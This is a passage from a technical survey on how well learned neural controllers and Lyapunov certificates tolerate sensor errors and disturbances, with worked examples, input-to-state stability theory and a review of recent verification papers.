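### Two controllers with the same certificate

In the running example, x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u with u = −kx, V = |x| and ρ = 1. The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.8x when k = 3 and x⁺ = −0.8x when k = 19, and both have κ = 0.2. A noise-free simulation would show a difference, since the state changes sign at every step when k = 19. But the certificate condition depends only on |x⁺| and |x|, and |x⁺| = 0.8|x| at every state under both controllers, so no noise-free check of this certificate can distinguish them.

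With measurement error, the loops are

x⁺ = 0.8x − 0.3e  (k = 3),
x⁺ = −0.8x − 1.9e  (k = 19).

C is 0.3 for k = 3 and 1.9 for k = 19. The tolerated error is therefore 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.667 for k = 3 and 0.2/1.9 ≈ 0.105 for k = 19, and the ultimate bounds are 1.5ε and 9.5ε. These bounds are tight. For example, with k = 3, if x = 1 and the error is −2/3, the next state is exactly 1, and a more negative error pushes the state past 1.

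It would be easy to conclude that a lower gain is always safer. The table shows otherwise.

| Gain k | Decay rate κ | C | Tolerated ε | Ultimate bound on the size of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.0099 | 101ε |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.667 | 1.5ε |
| 11 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.909 | 1.1ε |
| 19 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.105 | 9.5ε |

With k = 1.01, errors barely affect the input, but they accumulate because the state recovers so slowly. The best gain is k = 11, which would take the state to the target in one step if the reading were exact. No controller can tolerate an error above 0.909 on this plant. For example, if ε were 0.95, the states 0.95 and −0.95 could both give an initial reading of zero. The controller would have to choose the same input for both, and any input that keeps one inside the region lets the other out. Training should therefore aim for a large κ relative to C, since penalizing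 the controller's slope alone could reduce the error tolerance.

The effect of the error also depends on how it changes over time. A constant bias of size ε moves the resting point to 1.5ε when k = 3 but only to about 1.06ε when k = 19, because the overshoot at one step partly cancels the overshoot at the next. With k = 19, the state reaches 9.5ε only if the error changes sign at every step. An engineer who tested both controllers with a miscalibrated sensor would therefore prefer k = 19, even though it tolerates less than a sixth as much error in the worst case.

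### Why the bound can be pessimistic

The figures for the running example are exact because V = |x| is equally steep everywhere except at its kink. A quadratic V is flat near the target, which a single L_V for the whole region does not reflect. With V = x² and k = 3, κ is 0.36, L_V is 2 and C is 0.6. The tolerated error is then 0.6, close to the true 0.667. But the ultimate bound is x² ≤ 1.67ε, which for ε = 0.01 gives |x| ≤ 0.129, whereas the true limit is 0.015.

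Applying the bound repeatedly tightens it. Once the state is known to reach and stay in the set |x| ≤ 0.129, one can recompute L_V on that smaller set, which gives a smaller ultimate bound. These bounds on |x| converge to 1.67ε, or 0.0167 here.

For networks the bound is even looser, because C multiplies three worst-case values that may occur at different states. For example, the controller may be steepest near the target, where V is flat, while V is steepest at the edge of the region.

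### What input limits do

A real actuator has a largest and a smallest input. Let D be the difference between them. However wrong the reading is, it can't change the input by more than D, so the term Cε in the margin bound never exceeds L_V·L_u·D. If that number is at most κρ, no false reading can drive the state out of the region, even one chosen by an attacker with complete control of the sensor.

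This is rarely enough for an unstable plant. In the running example, an attacker can report a state of zero at every step. The controller then applies no input, and the state grows by 10% per step until it leaves the region, whatever the limits are.

Input limits can still help with moderate errors. If the input must stay between −3 and 3, the controller with k = 19 applies −3 or 3 whenever the reading is more than 0.158 from the target. The magnitude of the next state is still at most 0.8|x|, so the nominal certificate doesn't change. But when the true state is near 1, an error of 0.1 now has no effect, because the input is at its limit for both the true state and the reading. The tolerated error rises from 0.105 to 0.79, compared with 0.667 for k = 3. For ε = 0.05, the state settles to within 0.18 of the target instead of 0.475, though k = 3 brings it to within 0.075.

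The margin bound stays at 0.105 despite this improvement, because L_π is still 19 close to the target. Checking pairs of states and errors could prove the larger figure.

### A tolerance that doesn't depend on the controller

The margin bound is useless if the controller is extremely steep, and it doesn't apply to a discontinuous one, for which L_π doesn't exist. Sontag describes another argument that avoids both problems by applying the certificate at the reading instead of the true state. He gives it in continuous time, but it also works in discrete time.

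Write y = x + e for the reading. If the plant really were at y, the input π(y) would be the intended one and the next value of V would be at most (1 − κ)V(y). The plant is actually at x, a distance of at most ε away, and receives the same input. Let L_x be the Lipschitz constant of the plant in its state with the input held fixed. The actual next state is then within L_x·ε of the imagined one. V(y) also differs from V(x) by at most L_V·ε. Together these give

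V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + L_V·(L_x + 1 − κ)·ε.

The controller's slope has disappeared. Any controller with this certificate therefore tolerates errors up to

κρ / [L_V·(L_x + 1 − κ)],

provided that the certificate also holds for every reading, which means slightly beyond the level ρ.

In the running example, L_x = 1.1 and L_V = 1, so with κ = 0.2 the guaranteed tolerance is 0.2/1.9 = 0.105. This equals the tolerance for k = 19, so that controller is the least tolerant one the certificate allows. The certificate permits any input between −3x and −19x, and a controller that switches back and forth between these extremes still tolerates 0.105.

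So a nominal certificate in discrete time implies some robustness, and the amount depends only on the plant, V and κ. This amount may be very small; for example, the same formula gives less than 0.0005 with κ = 0.001. But it is often easier to compute than a useful bound on L_π, and one can take the larger of the two tolerances.

### Continuous controllers always have some tolerance

Both formulas need Lipschitz constants. A weaker conclusion holds without them if the plant, the controller and V are continuous and V strictly falls everywhere in the region except at the target. For a small c, the states with V between c and ρ are the region minus a small neighbourhood of the target. If these states form a closed and bounded set, the fall in V has a positive minimum on that set. By continuity, a small enough error changes V by less than this minimum, so V still falls throughout the set. By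 the same reasoning, a small enough error can't move a state from the neighbourhood out of the region.

For any neighbourhood of the target, there is some positive error bound under which every trajectory in the region ends up in or very near that neighbourhood. The argument gives no way to find the size of this bound. The bound shrinks to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks to the target, because the fall in V vanishes there. Sontag notes that trajectories still converge to the target if the error stays much smaller than the state, as it might with a sensor whose error is proportional to its reading.

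This argument requires a bounded region. On an unbounded region, the decrease in V might be positive everywhere but still too small to offset the effect of the error as the state grows. Results for all starting states are therefore much harder to get.

### Input-to-state stability

Control theorists describe a loop that degrades gracefully by the property of *input-to-state stability*. Applied to measurement error, it requires that

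size of x at time t ≤ β(size of x at time 0, t) + γ(largest error so far)

for every starting state and every bounded error signal. The function β shrinks to zero as time passes, and it is small when the starting state is near the target. The function γ is increasing and zero at zero. The state's eventual distance from the target then depends on the size of the errors and no longer on where it started. For the running example with k = 3, the estimate is |x| ≤ 0.8ᵗ|x₀| + 1.5ε, where x₀ is the starting state, and it holds for any ε because the loop is linear and nothing confines it to |x| < 1.

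A learned certificate normally gives only a local version. Applying the margin bound repeatedly gives a bound of the required form, but it holds only for initial states inside the certified region and measurement errors up to κρ/C.

Input-to-state stability also has its own kind of Lyapunov function. Sontag reports the theorem that, in continuous time, a system has the property exactly when some smooth V satisfies

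V̇ ≤ −α(size of x) + γ(size of the error)

for increasing, unbounded functions α and γ that are zero at zero. These needn't be the same γ as before. Looking for a V whose condition contains an error term therefore loses nothing, because every loop with the property has one.

A control loop that is stable without errors can become unstable with them. One of Sontag's examples is ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)v, where v is an error in the actuator. When v is zero, the state converges to zero from any starting point. If v stays at 1, the state goes to infinity in finite time. Even an error that fades to zero can make the state grow without bound, because the factor x² + 1 magnifies the error more as the state gets larger. This loop comes from a textbook design that cancels the plant's nonlinearity with u = −2x/(x² + 1). Adding −x to the controller fixes this by producing a restoring term −x³, which outgrows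 x² + 1.

A loop may also tolerate short bursts of error but fail under persistent error. Sontag's example is ẋ = −arctan(x) + v. The restoring term never exceeds π/2, so a constant input of π/2 makes the state grow without bound, but a burst with a small integral moves it only slightly. Sontag calls this weaker form of stability *integral* input-to-state stability.

### Why stabilisability doesn't imply robustness to sensors everywhere

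Sontag says that if a controller can stabilise a plant from every starting state, one can choose the controller so that the loop is also input-to-state stable with respect to actuator errors, which are added to the controller's output. This does not hold in general for errors e in the state the controller reads. Nešić and Sontag (1998) describe a counterexample by Randy Freeman, a simple plant with its full state available for measurement, where no controller of the form u = π(x + e) makes the loop input-to-state stable with respect to e.

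Freeman's plant is in continuous time. The difficulty is easier to see in a discrete-time plant (which isn't his):

x⁺ = x³ + u.

With exact readings, u = −x³ takes every state to the target in one step. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.01, the states 100 and 100.02 can both produce the reading 100.01, and the controller must then apply the same input to both. Their cubes differ by about 600, so for any input, at least one of the next states is 300 or more from the target, although both states started about 100 away. The next reading leaves the same uncertainty about a larger state, and the worst case grows at every step.

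The same plant is easy to control on a bounded region. For starts with |x| ≤ 1 and errors up to 0.1, the controller u = −x³ keeps the next state within |x⁺| ≤ 0.331. Freeman's result therefore does not rule out learned certificates, since they cover bounded regions. It does mean that the error tolerance of a small certified region cannot be expected to hold when the region is enlarged. For x⁺ = x³ + u, the tolerance of any controller shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the region.

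Freeman's plant is easier to protect against measurement noise than the cubic one, where even a controller with perfect memory would fail. *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, by Sanfelice and Teel, designs a controller that combines continuous control with discrete logic and applies it to Freeman's example. For the class of plants the paper considers, the controller guarantees a practical form of input-to-state stability, which in control theory usually means that a small deviation may remain even without noise.

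### Plants that need a discontinuous controller

Some plants have no continuous stabilising controller. Sontag's example is a shopping cart whose back wheels can't slip sideways. If the cart stands to one side of its parking place and points straight ahead, it has to turn before it can approach. It can turn left or right, and at some orientation the choice has to jump from one to the other. By Brockett's theorem, a continuous-time plant can have a continuous stabilising controller only if it can produce every sufficiently small velocity using states near the target and some input. The cart can't produce a purely sideways velocity when it points ahead, so it has no such controller. Jointly training a smooth V and a continuous controller for this task therefore can't succeed, however large the networks are.

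Whether a plant like this can tolerate sensor errors depends on its *control Lyapunov functions*. Such a function V has the property that at every state except the target, some permitted input makes V fall. It doesn't specify a controller. Sontag reports two theorems that differ only in how smooth V is:

- A plant has a continuous control Lyapunov function exactly when suitable inputs can drive it to the target from every state, without large detours.
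- A plant has a continuously differentiable one exactly when some controller, possibly discontinuous, stabilises it despite small errors in both the reading and the actuator, however fast the controller samples.

The smoothness of V matters because the proof applies the certificate at the measured state y = x + e, while the system is at x. In continuous time, the certificate guarantees that V decreases at y along the direction of motion there, and the proof needs V to decrease at x along nearly the same direction. If the gradient of V is continuous, this holds for a small enough error e. If V has a kink between x and y, the gradients on the two sides may point in quite different directions, and a motion that lowers V on one side may raise it on the other. In the earlier example of motion round a circle, Sontag's V has a kink on the vertical axis, where the controller changes direction.

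Learned certificates often have kinks, from ReLU neurons or absolute values. These are harmless when the controller is continuous. The closed loop then tolerates small measurement errors for the reasons already given, and a classical theorem ensures that a smooth Lyapunov function exists even if the learned one has kinks. In discrete time, the argument uses only the Lipschitz constant of V, so kinks don't matter there either.

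A smooth control Lyapunov function doesn't guarantee a continuous stabilising controller. Sontag notes that if the input enters the plant linearly and some controller is robust to small errors, there is also one that is smooth away from the target. This can fail when the input enters nonlinearly. His example has three states whose velocities are u₂u₃, u₁u₃ and u₁u₂. The squared distance to the target is a smooth control Lyapunov function, so a robust controller exists, but no continuous controller stabilises the plant.

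### Sampling too fast

In discrete time, even a discontinuous controller with a nominal certificate tolerates some error, while in continuous time it may tolerate none. These results are consistent because the guaranteed tolerance depends on the length of the time step. When the controller samples twice as often, V has half as long to fall in each step, so κ is roughly halved and so is the guaranteed tolerance. This tolerance approaches zero as sampling becomes continuous.

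Sontag has a theorem of this kind for every plant that inputs can drive to the target. Suppose that the function in his construction falls at a rate of at least Δ per unit of time and has Lipschitz constant c, and that ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the plant in its state. The theorem allows errors up to

(Δ/4c)·e^(−ℓ) × (the shortest time between samples),

and away from the target the function still falls at least half as fast as intended. Samples mustn't be too far apart either, or the plant moves too much between corrections.

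A faster processor, by sampling more often, could make a discontinuous controller more vulnerable to noise, as the circle example shows. Suppose the state moves a distance s along the circle between samples. The controller can choose the wrong direction only when the true state is within ε of the top. If s is greater than 2ε, one step in either direction takes the state out of this zone, and every later reading gives the correct direction. If s is much smaller than ε, a bad sequence of measurement errors can keep turning the state back before it leaves the zone.

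One remedy is to make the controller hold each choice for a minimum time. Another, which Sontag also describes, is to give the controller an internal model of the plant. The controller then acts on the model's predicted state and resets the prediction only when the readings differ from it substantially, so small measurement errors can't cause repeated switching.

Ancona and Bressan (2001), in *Flow Stability of Patchy Vector Fields and Robust Feedback Stabilization*, restrict the discontinuities instead. Their controllers divide the state space into ordered patches. Motion within each patch is smooth and points inwards at the patch's boundary. Without errors, the state can move only to patches later in the order, so it can't switch back and forth. The guarantee requires the measurement error to have a small *total variation*, the sum of the sizes of all its rises and falls over the period.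 A constant bias has a total variation of zero and a slow drift has little. Sensor noise that jumps by 0.001 at each of a thousand samples has a total variation of 1, although no single error is large. The theorem is therefore more useful for slightly miscalibrated sensors than for noisy ones.

Actuator and measurement errors are still treated differently in later work. In *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input-to-State Stabilization*, Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag (2004) construct controllers that are input-to-state stable with respect to actuator errors, which may be large, but claim tolerance only to small measurement noise.

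### Which learned controllers are discontinuous

The networks are continuous, so a discontinuity usually comes from how a program uses them. Many reinforcement-learning controllers score a fixed list of actions and apply the one with the highest score. The scores vary continuously with the reading, but the chosen action jumps when the two highest scores cross. A continuous controller with finitely many possible outputs would have to apply the same one throughout any connected region, so it could not respond to changes in the reading there.

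*On Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability* (Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson, 2026) gives a minimal example of this restriction. The controller u = −x stabilises the plant ẋ = u. If the only inputs allowed are 1 and −1, no continuous controller stabilises it, but a discontinuous one does, with u = −1 for positive x and u = 1 for negative x.

Switching between controllers has the same effect. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) mentions thermostats, "bang-bang" controllers that jump between extreme inputs, and adaptive schemes that select the most suitable controller from a finite family. Learned counterparts include a program that chooses among several trained networks and one that hands control to a backup when a safety check fails.

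A jump in the controller can be harmless. With ẋ = u and inputs of 1 and −1, a wrong reading gives the wrong direction only when the state is within ε of the target. If the state moves a distance s between samples, it ends up within ε + s of the target and stays there, however small s is. This works because both inputs move the state towards the switching point, which is also the target. On the circle, both inputs move the state away from the switching point, so an error that reverses the direction brings the state back to it. To check whether a discrete-action controller is fragile, a designer should therefore look for boundaries between actions that are away from the target and that the state is meant to leave.

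## Exhaustive proofs that allow a bounded disturbance

The margin formulas give the amount of error that a finished nominal certificate tolerates. A designer can instead choose the tolerance in advance, train the controller and certificate on perturbed motion, and then run a checker that covers every perturbation up to that size. Researchers have done this for the disturbance w, which shifts the plant's true next state. Some of the resulting proofs also cover sensor error, provided that the controller's output doesn't change too sharply with its input.

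### Training against a learned adversary

*Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, adds an adversary network trained by reinforcement learning to destabilise the plant. At each step, the adversary can change physical quantities such as mass, pole length, friction or gravity within a fixed range. If the dynamics are unknown, it instead adds an offset to the next state predicted by a learned model. Training alternates between updating the controller and V to lower the Lyapunov risk under the current adversary, and training the adversary to destabilise the plant further under the new controller.

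In simulations of four tasks, these controllers settled under both random and adversarial perturbations, while plain neural Lyapunov control failed several tests. Training on uniformly random perturbations was not a reliable substitute, since on some tests with a car and a two-link pendulum it did worse than training with none.

The method is weak as a proof because it shows at most that V falls at every state against one particular adversary. Another sequence of changes within the same range might still make V rise. A program searches for counterexamples during training, but the evidence for robustness comes from simulation.

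### Requiring a fall for every possible next state

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, replace the single adversary with all perturbations up to a given size. The plant has to reach a goal set from an initial set without entering an unsafe set, and one function V serves as both Lyapunov and barrier function. For two levels α > β, it must satisfy

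V(x) ≤ β at every initial state,
V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state,
V(x) − V(y) ≥ d for every y within δ of f(x, π(x)),

where the last line applies at every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β. The nominal version requires the fall only for y = f(x, π(x)). The descent margin d is a fixed amount, unlike the decay rate κ, which is a fraction.

V starts at or below β and falls by at least d at every step, so it never reaches α and the state never becomes unsafe. V also can't fall below c, so the state must reach the goal within (β − c)/d steps. This guarantee doesn't ensure that the state stays in the goal, as an ultimate bound would.

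In the running example with k = 3, let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.2. Outside the goal, V = |x| falls by at least 0.04 per step, so the certificate remains valid under any disturbance smaller than 0.04.

One theorem shows that if V has Lipschitz constant L, a nominal certificate with margin d keeps a margin of d − Lδ under disturbances up to δ, so it remains valid while δ is below d/L. Multiplying V by ten multiplies both d and L by ten, which leaves this bound unchanged. If the plant moves only a distance s in one step from some state outside the goal, V can fall by at most Ls there, so d/L can't exceed s. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that a certificate tolerates disturbances larger than the plant's smallest step outside the goal.

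### Three training losses

All three methods start from a controller trained by reinforcement learning, fit V to it, and then train both together in a counterexample loop. They differ in how they treat the ball of possible next states.

The adversarial loss uses projected gradient descent to search the ball for the point y where V is highest, and penalises the networks if V(x) − V(y) is less than d. The search may miss the highest point, so zero loss doesn't prove that the condition holds, even at the sampled states.

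The neighbourhood loss avoids the search by assuming the worst case that the Lipschitz constant allows. It penalises any sampled state where V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) is less than d + Lδ. Zero loss establishes the condition only at the samples.

The third method, Lipschitz regularisation, trains for the nominal condition and penalises a steep V. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix, and the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. With ReLU neurons, the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on L, and the loss penalises any excess of this product over a target τ. The goal is to find the smallest τ that still allows training to succeed, since a very flat V can't fall by d at every step. On the docking task described below, training succeeded with τ = 1 but did not succeed within 12 hours with τ = 0.8.

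A large margin d is just as important. With regularisation on the docking task, the certified disturbance was 0.012 for d = 0.01 and 0.003 for d = 0.001. The paper therefore first finds the largest d that ordinary training can achieve and keeps it for the robust methods.

### The check, and a gap in the theorem

The checker is Marabou, a solver for formulas that contain neural networks. It handles ReLU networks exactly but not the sine in the pendulum's dynamics, which is enclosed between piecewise linear bounds. After training, the check is repeated with different values of δ to find, to within 0.0001, the largest one that passes.

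This direct check matters because the theorem doesn't quite apply to the certificates in the experiments. There, V is −10 throughout the goal and 1.2 throughout the unsafe set, whatever the network outputs. V therefore jumps at the edges of both sets and has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose that V(x) = 0.5 and the intended next state is just inside the goal, where the network outputs 0.6. The nominal check passes because V is −10 there, but a tiny disturbance can leave the state just outside the goal, where V is about 0.6 and thus higher than at x. A low L for the network doesn't prevent this, but checking V, with these fixed values, over the whole ball would find it.

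The direct check also gives much larger bounds than the theorem. For the regularised pendulum certificate, τ = 3 limits L for Euclidean distance. The disturbance bound δ applies to each of the two coordinates separately, so the state can move up to √2·δ, and the relevant constant is 3√2 ≈ 4.24. With d = 0.005, the theorem would allow disturbances up to 0.005/4.24 ≈ 0.0012, about a seventh of the 0.0084 that Marabou proved. For docking, with four coordinates, τ = 1 and d = 0.01, the theorem would give 0.005, and Marabou proved 0.0172. The theorem assumes that V is as steep as possible exactly where it falls least, which presumably happens at few states, if any.

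Part of the difference comes from a weaker requirement, since V has to fall by only 0.000001 per step in the final check. If V ranges from 0 to 1 outside the goal, a fall of 0.005 per step brings the pendulum to the goal within 200 steps, or 10 seconds. A fall of 0.000001 per step guarantees arrival only within a million steps, or about 14 hours. The pendulum would probably arrive much sooner, but the proof at the largest certified δ doesn't show that.

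### Certified and simulated tolerance

The two plants are a two-state pendulum and a four-state spacecraft docking in a plane. The table gives the largest certified δ from the main experiment, followed by the average over five trials in a repeat of that experiment.

| Training | Pendulum | Pendulum, five trials | Docking | Docking, five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (baseline) | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
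| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |

Wang and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 4.6 times. In the main experiment, the tolerated disturbance δ rose from 0.0015 to 0.0084, which is 5.6 times the baseline and therefore an increase of 460%. But that baseline was unusually poor. Over five trials, the best method roughly doubled the tolerance on both plants. For the pendulum, a δ of 0.0084 means that the disturbance may shift the angle by about half a degree and the angular speed by 0.0084 radians per second at each 0.05-second step.

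The paper also reports simulations of the controllers from 10,000 starting states. At each step, an attacker chose a perturbation within the bound to maximise V, and a run succeeded if it reached the goal within 200 steps without becoming unsafe. With perturbations up to 0.01, the baseline pendulum controllers succeeded in 39% of runs, the regularised ones in 70% and the adversarially trained ones in 89%. The regularised controllers succeeded in every run at 0.008, so their certified bound of 0.0084 looks close to the real limit.

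Adversarial training was less reliable against perturbations larger than those used in training. On the docking task, training used perturbations up to 0.01. At 0.05, the method succeeded in only 17% of runs, below the baseline's 34%, while the two Lipschitz methods stayed above 80%.

With random perturbations of size up to 0.05, every controller on both plants succeeded in every run. Even the baseline pendulum controllers succeeded, though they failed more than half the time against an attacker limited to a fifth of that size. Random perturbations in different directions partly cancel, so this test didn't show any difference between the controllers.

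### The perturbed state is the true state

Wang and colleagues mention sensor noise as one reason the next state may differ from the predicted one. But in their model, the plant actually moves to the perturbed state, and the controller reads that state exactly at the next step. Their proof covers this disturbance to the state, w, and they list perturbed observations among problems for future work.

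In the running example, the gains k = 3 and k = 19 share a certificate, and with the goal |x| ≤ 0.2, both tolerate disturbances below 0.04. Dividing this bound by their error factors of 0.3 and 1.9 gives the reading errors that the same proof covers, up to about 0.13 for k = 3 but only 0.02 for k = 19.

The general rule compares δ with L_u·L_π·ε, the most that a reading error can move the next state. If

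L_u·L_π·ε ≤ δ,

then every next state that a faulty reading can cause lies in the ball that the checker has already covered. The proof transfers without another run of the checker, and the steepness of V no longer appears, because the checker has dealt with it. Any real disturbance has to share the same allowance, so with both present the condition is L_u·L_π·ε plus the size of the disturbance at most δ.

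By this rule, the docking certificate allows about 200 times the input error that the pendulum certificate allows, although its δ is only about twice as large. In the pendulum model, one unit of torque changes the angular speed by 8 in a single step, so a δ of 0.0084 covers a torque error of about 0.001, when the torque can range from −1 to 1. If the controller had a Lipschitz constant of 1, it could tolerate a reading error of about 0.001 radians, or 0.06 degrees. One newton of thrust changes the spacecraft's speed by only a twelfth of a unit per step, so a δ of 0.0172 covers a thrust error of about 0.2 newtons, a tenth of the full range.

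These calculations need a value for L_π, but none of the three losses limits it, because they constrain the steepness of V and not of the controller. The robust guarantee for a controlled plant in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) depends on a related assumption, added explicitly, that every controller is Lipschitz continuous.

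The size of ε can also be a problem when an observer supplies the reading. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) adds noise of up to 0.033 to the output of a two-dimensional oscillator, and the certified bound on the eventual estimation error is 0.685. Part of that bound would remain without noise, but the ε that enters the rule is still about twenty times the sensor error, and only a controller with a wide margin for error could tolerate it.

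### Lipschitz networks and errors that persist at the target

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, do limit how fast the controller's output can change with its input. They build both networks from layers that can't magnify differences between inputs, then scale the result, so the designer can choose each network's Lipschitz bound before training. The bounds hold everywhere, including just outside the certified region, where a noisy reading may fall.

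Their plant runs in continuous time and has a disturbance term G·w, where the matrix G determines which parts of the state the disturbance can push. The size of w may be anything up to a known function δ(x) of the state. The certificate has to satisfy

∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)G‖·δ(x) ≤ −ω(x) wherever ‖x‖ ≥ μ,

where ω is positive away from the target. The second term on the left is the fastest that any permitted disturbance can raise V. Because w enters linearly, the worst w simply points in the direction that raises V most, and a formula replaces the search over disturbances.

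The bound on the disturbance depends on the state, but it can stay positive at the target because V doesn't have to decrease inside the ball of radius μ. It can therefore cover disturbances that persist near the target, as well as those that fade there, as the effect of a slightly wrong model often does. The proof requires a level set of V that contains the ball. Every trajectory that starts close enough then ends up in the smallest such set and stays there. In the pendulum example, μ is 0.3 and the disturbance includes a torque of 0.1·sin(2πt), which never dies out.

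Sensor errors with a constant bound therefore fit this framework if they act through the channels that G describes. In four of the paper's examples, the disturbance enters alongside the input, so the transfer rule reduces to dividing the permitted disturbance by the controller's Lipschitz bound. The last column of the table below gives the result of this division, which does not appear in the paper. The calculation assumes that the sensor error replaces the persistent disturbance in each example.

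| Plant | Permitted disturbance of the input | Controller's Lipschitz bound | μ | Sensor error covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.1 | 38 | 0.3 | 0.0026 |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.033 |
| Third-order system | 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Cart-pole | 0.021 | 84 | 0.05 | 0.00025 |

The proof would allow the pendulum's sensor an error of up to 0.15 degrees, and would then guarantee that the state reaches a neighbourhood that extends at least 17 degrees from upright. The cart-pole's sensor would have to be ten times as accurate.

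For the paper's other two main examples, a planar drone and an eight-state robot arm, the proofs give no guarantee under measurement noise. The drone's certificate allows a horizontal gust. But a wrong reading changes the thrust of both propellers, which also affects vertical motion and rotation, where the certificate allows no disturbance. Similarly, the arm's certificate allows one vertical force, but a wrong reading affects four motors.

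Wei and colleagues acknowledge that steep controllers are sensitive to measurement noise and suggest passing the readings through a standard filter or state estimator. This would help in practice, but a filter has its own internal state and reacts with a delay. The certificate was proved for a loop without either, so the proof would no longer apply.

The proofs also depend on a numerical tolerance. The checker reports success when its upper and lower bounds are within 0.000001 of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. For the drone and the arm, V must fall at a rate of at least 0.000001·‖x‖, which is smaller than this tolerance when ‖x‖ is below 1. If a proof ended this way, V could still rise very slowly at some states.

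### A condition over states and reading errors

The transfer rule multiplies worst cases, so it will often reject controllers that are in fact tolerant. A checker could test the effect of the error directly. The condition that follows is a derivation, and none of the works discussed so far proves it for a jointly trained pair of networks. For every state x in the box B and every error e of size at most ε, write x⁺ = f(x, π(x + e)) and require that

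either V(x) ≥ ρ, or x⁺ is in B and V(x⁺) ≤ max((1 − κ)V(x), ρ₀).

Here the inner level ρ₀ is smaller than ρ. From a state between the two levels, V either shrinks by the fraction κ or drops to ρ₀ or below in one step. From a state inside the inner level set, (1 − κ)V(x) is below ρ₀, so the next state is also in the set. Every trajectory from the certified region therefore reaches the inner set in finitely many steps and stays there. This condition, unlike the nominal one, can hold at the target.

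In the running example with k = 3, the largest possible next value of V is 0.8|x| + 0.3ε. If the checker must prove a decay rate of 0.1, the smallest inner level that works is 2.7ε. At a rate of 0.05 it is 1.9ε, and as the rate approaches zero it approaches 1.5ε, the true ultimate bound. A designer can therefore prove convergence to a smaller neighbourhood by accepting a slower guaranteed rate.

The difficulty is that giving every coordinate of the reading its own error doubles the number of variables. On a graphics processor, Wei and colleagues' program proved the decrease of V in 0.7 seconds for the pendulum (two dimensions), 13 seconds for the cart-pole (four), 8 minutes for the drone (six) and 9.5 hours for the arm (eight). The plants and networks differ, so these times are only a rough guide. On these figures, a pendulum with two reading errors would be easy, and a cart-pole with four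 would take hours. A drone with six would take about five years, even if each further pair of dimensions multiplied the time only by 68, as the last pair did.

The cart-pole check took 13 seconds when the program used bounds on second and third derivatives as well as Lipschitz constants. With Lipschitz constants alone, it hadn't finished after four hours. Wei and colleagues show that, for a smooth function of n variables, second-derivative bounds reduce the exponent in the worst-case number of boxes from n to n/2, though doubling n still roughly squares that number.

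The check takes less computation if it searches over inputs instead of reading errors, which is possible because the error affects the plant only through the input. For each state, the checker can bound the inputs that the controller might produce from any reading within ε, and then test the decrease for every input in that range. This reduces the search from eight dimensions to five for the cart-pole, which has one input, and from twelve to eight for the drone, which has two. With a single input and a continuous controller, the test is no stricter at any given state than searching over reading errors, because the possible inputs fill the whole range between the smallest and the largest.

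In continuous time, even those variables can disappear. If the plant has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate of change of V is linear in the input, and a faulty reading can raise it by at most ‖∇V(x)g(x)‖·L_π·ε. The condition becomes

∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)g(x)‖·L_π·ε ≤ −ω(x) wherever ‖x‖ ≥ μ.

This is the inequality that Wei and colleagues already check, with g(x) in place of G and L_π·ε in place of δ(x). Their program should need only small changes to verify it, in the same number of dimensions. The inequality would also apply to the drone, since g(x) includes every channel through which the propellers act. The Lipschitz bound on the controller, which they chose to speed up verification, would then also limit the effect of sensor error.

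## Exhaustive proofs for a controller that estimates the state from sensors

So far the controller has received a reading of every state variable, exact or slightly wrong. When the sensors cover only part of the state, the controller has to rely on an observer, which produces an estimate x̂ of the state. The sensor output is y = s(x), where s is the *sensor map* (papers usually call it h, but here h stands for a barrier function). The measurement error is now e = x̂ − x. It changes from step to step by a rule that a proof can use, so it isn't an arbitrary number below ε.

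### Why two separate proofs are not enough

For a linear plant, an engineer can design the controller and the observer separately. Give the running example, x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, the observer

x̂⁺ = 1.1x̂ + 0.1u + q(y − x̂),  with y = x.

It runs a copy of the plant and corrects the copy by q times the difference between the actual output and the predicted one. Subtracting the plant's equation gives e⁺ = (1.1 − q)e. Neither x nor u appears, so for any q between 0.1 and 2.1 the error dies out under every controller. With q = 0.6 and u = −3x̂, the loop is

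x⁺ = 0.8x − 0.3e,  e⁺ = 0.5e,

and the state converges as e fades.

This can fail for a nonlinear plant. Take x⁺ = x³ + u with the controller u = −x̂³, which reaches the target in one step from any state if the estimate is exact. The observer x̂⁺ = y³ + u + (x̂ − y)/2, again with y = x, halves its error at every step from any start. Both parts pass their own test everywhere. But if the plant starts at 4 and the estimate at 5, the next states are −61, about −5,500 and about −23 million. The error does shrink, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, but the plant magnifies what is left of it faster than the observer removes it. (A controller could simply read y here, so the example only shows that the two proofs don't combine.)

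The plant's state and the estimation error usually affect each other, because e⁺ contains f(x̂, u) − f(x, u), which depends on the plant's state. The observer's proof then holds only while the plant stays in some region, and the controller's proof that it stays there assumes a good estimate. One way to avoid this circularity is to show that the error is below the controller's tolerance from the first step. An ultimate bound on e isn't enough, since the plant may leave the region before the estimate settles. The other way is to prove a single statement about the controller and observer together.

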